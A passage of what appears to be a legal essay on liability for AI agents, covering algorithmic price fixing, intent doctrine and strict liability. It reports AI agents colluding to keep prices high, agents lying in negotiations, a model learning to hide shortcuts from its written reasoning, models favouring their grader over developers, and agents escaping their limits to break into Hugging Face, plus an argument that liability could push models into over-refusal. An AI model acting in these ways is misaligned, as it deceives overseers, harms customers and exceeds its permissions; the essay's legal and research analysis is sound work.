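Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible, since only one complaint alleged pooled data. The Ninth Circuit had noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information. Its ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. But Kully and Kadoura (2026) point out in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* that the trial judge in the Atlantic City case found that the same complaint never clearly alleged pooling. They attribute the difference partly to the appeal judges' general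 suspicion of pricing algorithms. It is also odd for the law to depend on how two groups of lawyers described products from the same company, when no court has yet determined whether Cendyn pooled its clients' data.

The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from higher prices and lower occupancy. The Ninth Circuit considered it normal business behaviour for a hotel to switch from seeking occupancy to seeking profit. The Third Circuit thought the behaviour made sense only if competitors were cooperating. It may have been too confident, since a footnote in its own opinion shows that gambling fell from about 72% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room prices may account for some of that shift, but it also suggests that rooms had become worth pricing for profit in their own right.

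Neither ruling settles how antitrust law applies when software sets prices itself. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a company restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. That question will matter more as companies replace advisory tools with agents that set prices without human approval.

### RealPage and a prosecutor's view of intent

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee let tenants' claims against RealPage and a group of landlords go ahead. Kully and Kadoura report that the most persuasive evidence of agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that RealPage would demand the same from competing landlords and use it all to recommend rents.

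The Justice Department settled its own civil case against RealPage in November 2025. According to Glad, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. It can still sell pricing software. The settlement restricts the flow of data between competitors because that flow lets each landlord's rent depend on what the others are privately doing. According to Hovenkamp, a July 2026 settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that used the software, went further and in some circumstances forbids even exchanging competitively relevant price information with other landlords.

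Glad also discussed large language models in his speech, though he said he was not previewing a theory for prosecutions. He described two competitors that each feed private data into the same model and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the other's prices, he said, the antitrust analysis begins there and may end there. In his view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", so what matters is what people knew and what they did about it, regardless of who wrote the code. He warned that engineers and data scientists could be witnesses or defendants.

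That covers people who knowingly use a model to coordinate. His suggestion that an ordinary chatbot might become a hub, because many AI companies train on users' inputs, is less convincing. One hotel's prices would be a tiny part of the training data, and it would be hard to show that competitors used the model on the understanding that their secrets would reappear in its recommendations.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

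Suppose that two shops each buy a pricing agent from a different developer and tell it to maximise profit. The shops share no data, have no common supplier and never communicate, yet both agents settle on high prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that this can happen. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price will be in each situation. The basic version had two sellers, each choosing from fifteen prices and seeing only what both had charged in the previous round.

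The sellers typically captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. To see what held prices up, the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back up over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting with a temporary price cut, which is how the petrol stations keep their prices high.

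This was an important result, but such programs are impractical for a real business. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and no shop can afford that many mistakes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they start with a good deal of business knowledge and can follow instructions in plain English.

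In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and sales and its own notes from earlier rounds. No instruction mentioned collusion. One version of the instructions told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A compliance officer would be unlikely to object to either wording, so a manager could cause a large rise in prices without knowing that the wording affects them.

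GPT-4 is an old model, and newer studies examine whether the result holds under more realistic conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies usually match identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real competitors may use different models, prompts and data. They may also differ in patience, and as the petrol stations showed, a seller that cares mainly about this week's profit will undercut its rival however patient the rival is. The paper tests such differences with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Real markets could also be less varied than the objection assumes, because many companies may buy from the same few developers. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse a theoretical market in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model, with a parameter for its built-in bias in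 recommending prices. A shared bias could push both prices up even if the sellers pooled no data, so the test that reconciles the two hotel cases would not detect it.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence outside the laboratory, in a study of German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. That fits learned coordination, but the researchers could not see the software and had to infer from price patterns which stations were using it.

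High prices can also arise without punishment. In Dou and colleagues' trading market, some of the programs had only learned the wrong lesson from unlucky results. Customers lose the same amount in both cases, but a program that makes this mistake is not coordinating with any other.

Under section 1 as courts now read it, nobody is liable for what the two shops' agents do, because the shops did not agree and the developers only sold software. If one shop's manager reads the agent's notes, sees that it is keeping prices up to avoid a price war, and leaves it running, the manager is still not liable, because the law would let a petrol station owner do the same in person. A trader who learned that an agent was spoofing, however, would be in serious legal trouble from that moment.

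In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a LessWrong post about a simulated market, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels, though their only stated goal was to maximise profit. One agent proposed to "set all asks at 63 next cycle". Two sales managers who exchanged that message would have made an illegal agreement, and their employers would usually be liable. If agents exchange it without their owners' knowledge, a court must decide whether software can commit a company to a conspiracy. The experimenters supplied the channel, so we cannot infer from the result how often agents would find one themselves.

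### Calling learned coordination an agreement

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that courts could reach the two shops without a new statute. In his view, tacit collusion is lawful for two practical reasons. Courts struggle to find a sensible order against it, as Turner argued, and parallel prices are ambiguous. He thinks software removes both problems. A court can order a company to stop using a collusive algorithm without setting the company's prices or hiding other companies' prices from it. Experts can also examine the algorithm, which they could never do with a station owner's thoughts.

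Sethi's tests depend on the kind of pricing algorithm. If programmers wrote a rule for punishing competitors who undercut, experts could find it in the code. If the algorithm learned its strategy, they could run it in a simulated market and see whether it settles into rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. If competitors share a pricing tool, experts could check whether average prices rise as more of them sign up. Choosing to design or adopt a collusive algorithm when a non-collusive one would work as well would supply the agreement missing from ordinary parallel pricing, which Sethi calls a "tacit agreement".

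The argument about remedies is persuasive. The argument about proof relies on algorithms following predictable rules, which Q-learning does more than language models do. Changing a sentence in the prompt changed the prices that GPT-4 reached, and an agent that colludes with a copy of itself may compete with a different model. Experts for the two sides could easily run different simulations and get opposite results. Dou's mistaken programs would pass a test that looks for punishment, even though their customers were paying too much.

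Sethi's proposal also stretches the word "agreement". It would impose liability for choosing an avoidably harmful algorithm, which is really a design-based rule. That may be a good rule, but under Section 1 it would carry triple damages, and Section 1 is also a criminal statute. A shopkeeper who has never heard of the other shop's software has made no commitment to anybody. Sethi answers that intent was never essential to an agreement, but that does not make it fair to call the shopkeeper a conspirator.

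### Keeping the rule, or regulating the tool

The best defence of the existing rule starts with the conduct it already covers. Hovenkamp's essay distinguishes sharing information from fixing prices. A company that collects sales data and sends back averages may help a market work, much as published commodity prices do. If it also gets each customer to commit to the price it recommends, it is running a cartel, even if the customers never speak to each other. For Hovenkamp, liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. That test was enough to bring RealPage to a settlement, and it may be enough in Atlantic City. Honest businesses also know what to avoid under it, so a shop that sets its own prices with its own data does not have to worry that a competitor's agent has learned to do the same.

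But the defence leaves the two shops' customers without a remedy, and Hovenkamp's essay does not solve that problem. A commenter asked him whether the law could apply to agents that communicate and learn to avoid price competition. It is unclear how his rule would apply in that case, because no human agreed to anything.

Another federal statute, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. The commission used it to challenge Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, and in 2024 a judge let the claim proceed. According to Sethi, though, the court thought a company acting alone would be liable only if it had anticompetitive intent. On that view, the two shops would not be liable under this statute, because they have no such intent.

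California has regulated the tool instead. AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to the older rule. It also bans distributing one while coercing somebody "to set or adopt a recommended price", even without proof that competitors agreed. Complaints are easier to bring too, because claimants under the state's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Hovenkamp reports that the law has already been used against software that recommends fuel prices from competing stations' data and can change the price at the pump.

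He also thinks AB 325 would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That is doubtful on the facts alleged, because the hotels were free to ignore the recommendations, and a licence that let them do so does not look like coercion. The scoring and override rules alleged in the Atlantic City case would better support a claim of coercion.

The law does little about the two shops. They use different agents, so they have no common algorithm. If both had bought the same agent, it might qualify as one, provided that it used competitors' data, but nobody coerced the shops. Sethi's simulated market could be more useful as a required test than as proof of conspiracy. A regulator could require developers to test each pricing agent against copies of itself and against competitors' products before selling it, and could order changes when prices stay high. This would not require calling anyone a conspirator,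 and if the test were unreliable, a developer would face a delay instead of triple damages.

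## Whether intent can be found in an AI agent or its makers

When a person trades or sets prices, courts infer intent from emails, testimony and conduct. With ordinary software, they can also question whoever wrote it. At the trial that led to the first criminal conviction for spoofing with a high-speed trading program, the programmer testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for something that worked "like a decoy". Nobody asked the agent that learned to spoof, or the two shops' pricing agents, to do what they did, so no one could give similar testimony about them.

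### Bathaee's black boxes

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, predicted that this problem would make intent tests unworkable across much of the law. A machine-learning system learns its methods from data, so its instructions show what it is for but not how it will do it. Bathaee called a system a strong black box if nobody can work out, even afterwards, how it reached a decision or which information mattered. Experts can probe a weak black box to get a rough ranking of which information mattered.

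His main example is a trading system that has a Twitter account and a single instruction to make a profit. It learns to repost news stories around the time of its trades, and to place orders and then withdraw them. A share price collapses, the system profits, and investors sue. Its creator can truthfully say he didn't design it to do either. He could have forbidden both, but failing to do so is at most careless.

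Tests that examine someone's reasons have the same problem. Suppose a bank uses AI to value the homes that back its mortgage securities. American law treats a valuation as an opinion, and an investor who says it was false must generally show that the bank did not believe it. The investor cannot show this if the bank trusted the system. Causation is also harder to establish, because a defendant is usually liable only for harm of a foreseeable kind, and a creator who cannot predict a system's methods will say that nobody could have foreseen the result.

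Bathaee would vary the rule according to how closely people supervise the system and how well they can understand it. If they supervise it and can understand it, ordinary intent tests still work. If they supervise a system they cannot understand, their decision to rely on it becomes evidence of their state of mind. For a transparent system that runs by itself, he would use the test for employers who hire, train or supervise staff badly. For an opaque system that runs by itself, the court would ask only whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. If not, the creator or user would be liable even for harm they could not foresee.

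That last step is awkward, because the same article rejects strict liability as a general rule on the ground that developers cannot guard against what they cannot predict. Bathaee can reply that developers at least know an opaque system may surprise them, and can choose where to use it. This is a good reply, but a court that followed it would be judging the decision to deploy instead of looking for intent, and that is a design-based rule.

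His diagnosis also fits today's agents less well. They write out much of their reasoning and keep logs, and experts can rerun them under altered conditions or examine their internal computations, so few of them are strong black boxes in his sense. That evidence is discussed below, after the question of how much a court can decide from what the people involved knew.

### What the programmer knew

Singapore's highest court has dealt with a simple version of the problem. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine, using a program that B2C2's director, Boonen, had designed. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case those orders ran out. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine left the exchange short of orders, and Quoine's software began buying ether for two customers at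 the best price available. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. A contract can fail on that ground, but only if one side knew, or in some cases should have known, that the other was mistaken. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court looked at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. The program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work backwards from what it did to what he had put into it. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit that. They found he had not, and that he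 had added the price partly to keep the program running when data was missing. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the deal.

The court would also have counted what Boonen learned after writing the program, if he had discovered the mistake before the trades and left the program running to profit from it. This part of the ruling suits AI agents well, because it would apply to the trader who learns from the compliance officer that an agent is spoofing and does nothing.

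Looking to a programmer's intent suits learned agents badly, because no programmer chose their outputs and they may respond differently to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state would count for such a system if no human is involved when the contract is formed. *Quoine* does not settle that question.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and found it artificial to look for foresight in a programmer. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the computers were doing. That was easy to answer, since Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

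Mance's test would apply to the spoofing firm from the first day, because any reasonable trader watching its orders would have recognised them as spoofing. But he proposed the test for a dispute in which B2C2 stood to lose only an accidental windfall. To convict someone of fraud on the same basis, a court would have to attribute to them knowledge they never had.

### Pooled knowledge and wilful blindness

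At a large developer, the kind of knowledge Boonen had about his program is spread among hundreds of people. Mukherjee and Chang draw on a 1987 American ruling that allows a court to combine it. The Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the appeal court approved an instruction to jurors to treat the combined knowledge of its employees as the bank's own. Other judges are more reluctant to combine knowledge in this way. An article on AI agents and criminal law on Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary, quotes a 2009 ruling in a case against Philip Morris, which held that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

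The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because employees' knowledge can be combined in a way that their purposes cannot. If one employee knows that an agent has reached the internet and another knows that it is collecting passwords, it is fair to say that the company knows both. But employees who each know something harmless do not collectively want a break-in.

Sometimes nobody involved intended any wrongdoing. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that lets an agent do its billing, with orders to maximise receipts and obey the law. Some months later the agent starts entering false codes that increase what the government pays. At worst, somebody was careless in training or checking the agent, but the crime of health care fraud requires a person to have acted "knowingly and willfully".

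Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Bathaee suggests that a trader who sees an agent constantly placing and cancelling orders, and then neither monitors nor restricts it, might meet this test. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, goes further, arguing that a company that declines to stress-test an opaque agent before using it in a high-risk field may have chosen not to know, since such tests are available.

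Treating a skipped test as willful blindness stretches the doctrine, which covers people who suspect something and avoid confirming it. People also skip tests because they are busy or short of money, and a developer who does so may have suspected nothing. The argument is much stronger if an early result looked alarming and someone cancelled the follow-up.

A developer may also face blame for what a customer does with an agent. This is harder to prosecute, because someone who helps with a crime is generally guilty only if they wanted it to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and prosecutors won convictions against three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated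 official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The seller of a general-purpose agent looks much more like FedEx, unless it adds features that only criminals would want.

### Reading intent from what an agent does

Gervais and Nay think it is a mistake to search for a guilty mind, because the law already finds intent without one. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke had to sell it, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay see intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or company behind the agent.

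Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system despite missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings, all introduced to obstruct it. In fifty trials it never switched to a different goal and almost never simply repeated a failed command. It finished more often when every obstacle was present than when the obstacles were mild, apparently because the harder conditions led it to abandon its whole approach and try another.

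In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One sought a low price and access to the source code, and the other sought revenue and protection for its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement. The agents regularly lied, inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

The first result is weaker evidence than Gervais and Nay suggest. An agent that sticks to its assigned task through every obstacle is doing as it was told, which is better evidence of the user's purpose than of any purpose of its own. The negotiation is more useful to a court because nobody had asked the agent to lie. It also helps show what a company should expect if it sends such an agent to bargain. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that both experiments were controlled and may not represent other systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran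 the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay offer this as further proof of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone to repeat the work.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how much it decided for itself, whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The last two are reasons to hold someone liable, but they are not evidence of what anyone intended. A judge who relied on them would be making a policy choice and calling it a finding of intent. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards lead to much the same result without calling it intent.

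Gervais and Nay would not hold software criminally guilty, because a conviction is supposed to punish, deter or shame, and they see no way to do any of these to software. They would prosecute people for deploying it recklessly, and they accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one.

Mukherjee and Chang use an agent's goals more cautiously, as evidence about humans. They compare the reward that developers write for a system to a company policy. A reward for getting round copyright protections would point to an intent to infringe, while an order to maximise engagement regardless of the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence. They treat an agent's predictions similarly. If its logs contain a prediction that an action was likely to cause harm, its developer can hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

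This works for a specific warning that somebody could have read, but less well for what they call embedded knowledge, the facts a model absorbs from its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has absorbed something about nearly every danger, so if a court attributed all of that knowledge to the developer, almost no danger would count as unforeseeable.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when users tell them to. Their proposal is for future agents as capable as human experts, especially in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits and the threat of damages is weak. Many legal duties refer to mental states, so the paper suggests ways to infer those of an agent. An agent could count as knowing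 any information entered into it, and its instructions would be evidence of its intent.

They also propose a test that avoids the problem. An agent would break the rule if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The law could give this violation a new name to distinguish it from the human crime. This approach makes sense because, in their scheme, an agent's mental state helps to establish whether the developer built a law-abiding product, and nobody has to prove that the developer wanted the law broken.

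### What technical evidence can prove

An agent's written reasoning seems the obvious place to look for its motive. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a person's written account of what they were doing and why. They add that a court should be slow to infer innocence just because the reasoning contains no guilty thoughts.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the training had taught it to leave them out. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

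A court should therefore treat an agent's written admission differently from the absence of one. When an agent writes that it lacks permission and then acts anyway, the text is good evidence that it had this information available, though the statement may not have influenced what it did next. A record with no such admission proves little unless the court also knows how the developer trained the model.

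Researchers can also test a motive by changing what a model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is better evidence of motive than anything a model writes about itself, because the researchers changed only the belief about who wanted what. But it is evidence of a general tendency, and a lawsuit is usually about one event.

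Interpretability could provide evidence from closer to the event. O'Keefe and colleagues hope it will eventually show whether a model foresaw a consequence (knowledge) and whether it treated that consequence as a reason to act (intent). Detecting deception is easier. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a simple detector on the numbers that Llama 3.3, an openly available model, computes as it processes text. One of their tests used the scenario in which an AI investment manager hides an insider trade. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat, the detector caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

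If one in a thousand of an agent's answers is deceptive, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most of the detector's flags wrong. In 100,000 answers, a detector that catches 95% of the deceptive ones would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A lawyer who searched a year of logs would therefore find many false flags. A flag on a trade that already looked suspicious for other reasons would be much stronger evidence. But the 1% rate comes from chat that had nothing to do with deception, and honest conversations about confidential mergers might trigger the detector more often.

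Finding a hidden goal is harder than flagging a lie. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. A claimant's expert will probably start with only the fourth team's access, so the outcome of a case might depend on whether the judge orders the developer to hand over the model. Anthropic could also tell the teams whether they were right because it had planted the goal, an advantage no court will have.

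### From an agent's goal to its maker's intent

Even if all this evidence were perfect and everyone agreed that an agent had set out to deceive, the claimant would have proved nothing about what its developers intended. Mukherjee and Chang describe an agent's goals as the encoded will of its creators, which is fair for a reward that somebody wrote down but wrong for a goal that emerged in training. If training teaches a model to please its grader even when its developers want something else, inferring their intent from its behaviour would attribute to them a goal they did not have.

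The law on dangerous animals makes the same distinction. In 2001, two large dogs belonging to Marjorie Knoller and her husband killed a neighbour in their San Francisco apartment building. The murder case against Knoller rested on about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, on repeated warnings, and on her admission that she could not control them. California's Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life, so the dogs' ferocity alone was not enough.

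A claimant can similarly connect an AI agent's goal to a person by proving that someone chose it, as Coscia chose his decoy, or discovered it and carried on. If neither happened, the claimant can show only carelessness at most.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been human, a prosecutor would have had an easy case, Ohm told the Senate. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but that also requires intentional access. Since nobody can charge the agents, the prosecutor has to prove intent at OpenAI.

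Under the timing rule in *Quoine*, everything that staff learned before the agents broke in would count. That includes the forbidden internet access in May, the alert in June and the takeover of an internal service in early July. If a court pooled what different employees knew, the company would be treated as knowing that its agents escaped their limits, coordinated with each other and seized control of computers. That would make a serious case for recklessness, but it would not show that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

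A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, because OpenAI did not run the software that might have alerted it to the break-in. But the prosecutor would have to show that somebody thought a break-in highly probable and left the software off to avoid finding out. The staff who advised in June that the run could continue do not seem to have thought a break-in highly probable. On the published evidence, a conviction under the federal statute looks unlikely.

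A civil claim could also treat the agent like an employee. Employers are often liable for deliberate wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs, and Gervais and Nay would extend this to agents pursuing a broad mandate. OpenAI's agents used forbidden means to do an assigned task, as employees in such cases often do. A court that accepted the comparison could attribute the agents' apparent knowledge to OpenAI without finding a guilty employee. The nonprofit suing OpenAI in California needs an argument like this, because the state's hacking law requires knowing access.

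### What California's AB 316 changes

The nonprofit hopes that the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, will help. The statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute applies to far more than agents, because its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

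The statute's rule is narrow because a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may still blame another person or company. The California Legislature's summary, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the rule as one for civil actions, so it would not apply to defendants in criminal cases.

A developer is not allowed to argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can apparently argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. Its best evidence for that will often be how independently the agent behaved, so judges will face the hard question of whether this is the forbidden argument in different words. A sensible reading of the rule would let the developer describe what the agent did and when anyone could have known about it, but not treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer whose choice breaks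 the chain of responsibility.

When different companies train, deploy and use an agent, the statute still lets each one blame the others. But none should be able to assign a share of the fault to the agent, because the statute refers to "any other person or entity" and software is property.

AB 316 also does not relieve the claimant of proving intent or knowledge where the claim requires it, and the defendant can still dispute the claim by denying having known. If an insurer sued a California hospital for fraud over its billing agent, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could still say that nobody there knew about the false codes, and if that were true, a claim that depended on an employee's knowledge would fail. This defense would help the hospital much less if the insurer sued for negligence, because the court would then ask why nobody had checked.

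## Strict liability as payment for harm regardless of fault

Under strict liability, the hospital would have to pay for the loss its billing agent caused, regardless of why nobody had checked the agent. American law imposes strict liability only in certain kinds of case. Two that might cover AI agents are harm from abnormally dangerous activities and vicarious liability like that of employers for their staff. Some claims over defective products are also strict.

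### Tigers, dynamite and delivery drivers

Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite must pay for the injuries that result, even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil uses these examples to argue that developers of the most advanced AI should be liable in the same way, a case he has been making since 2024.

Judges often use the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The 1977 version lists six factors to weigh: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The 2010 version requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even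 when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Drivers injure far more people than blasters do, but they are usually liable only for negligence because driving is in common use.

Vicarious liability instead requires that the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud, within the scope of the job. A delivery company pays if its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, however well it trained the driver. It does not pay if the driver robs a shop at lunchtime, because employees act outside the scope of the job when they go off on business of their own and are not trying to do anything for the company. The rule is therefore strict only towards the employer, since the victim must still prove that the employee did wrong, including any state of mind that the tort requires.

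Applying this to software means deciding what an agent's job is. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies. During the task, the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. If the fraud had helped get the supplies, a court could plausibly treat it as part of the job. Because it did not, holding the user or developer liable would stretch the doctrine a long way.

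### Weil's case against relying on negligence

Suppose a truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but if the driver hits one, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the view justified the detour. Economists distinguish the level of care, which is how safely someone does something, from the level of activity, which is how much they do it, if at all. Negligence law mainly governs care. A driver who had to pay for every injury would also have a reason to consider whether to take the detour.

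Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to treat AI developers like drivers. He expects courts to ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. In a 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil writes that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court could not identify a precaution the developer failed to take, but strict liability would still give the developer a reason to hold the model back. In Filan's 2024 interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he wanted a company with doubts about a model to consider waiting six months for better interpretability tools.

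His other complaint about negligence is that victims often cannot prove it. He describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who could not have discovered it with reasonable care. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented the theft. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, they would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or withhold it.

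Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to deal with this case. The developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort requires a state of mind, the jury would presume that the agent had it whenever they would infer it from a human's behaviour, unless the developer rebutted the presumption. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability, but without the limit to acts within the scope of the job. Fraud is an intent-based tort, but the developer's own state of mind would not matter under the bill, so its liability for fraud would be close to effects-based.

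Weil's argument is mostly about incentives. A customer harmed by an agent can switch to a competitor, but the developer loses no business by ignoring the risk that its agent will steal a stranger's identity. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues from fairness that people owe one another a kind of attention that a machine cannot give. Somebody who hands a task to a machine has therefore chosen to withhold that attention and should compensate anyone the machine hurts, even if handing over the task was reasonable. This argument fits a deployer who replaces a human receptionist better than it fits a developer who never dealt with the victim.

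### Paying for disasters that have not happened

Some harms are too large for any court to collect damages for, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil told Filan that liability insurance usually tops out at around $10 billion. He would therefore have courts use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of such harms in advance. When an AI system caused a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the larger risk the developer had taken.

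Weil gives the example of a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, the figure Filan gives for American regulators, the developer has imposed an expected loss of about $81 billion. The courts would spread that amount over the accidents that do reach them.

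Weil would base punitive damages on the size of the risk. Current law does not allow this, because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation.

Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities about which experts disagree widely. Weil replies that their errors matter little unless they are systematically too high or too low, since a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the average award. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so when awards are this large, those that are far too high would not be collected in full and would not make up for those that are far too low. Even unbiased juries would therefore leave developers paying less than the risk they had created.

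### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, even though the developer cannot charge for all the good the model does. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to compensate the victim, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher for everybody.

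The same pressure would affect individual answers. Suppose answering a question about medicine doses earns the developer one cent, is worth a dollar more to the average user than they pay, and causes ten cents of expected harm because a few people misuse the answer. Society gains 91 cents from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses nine and will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable.

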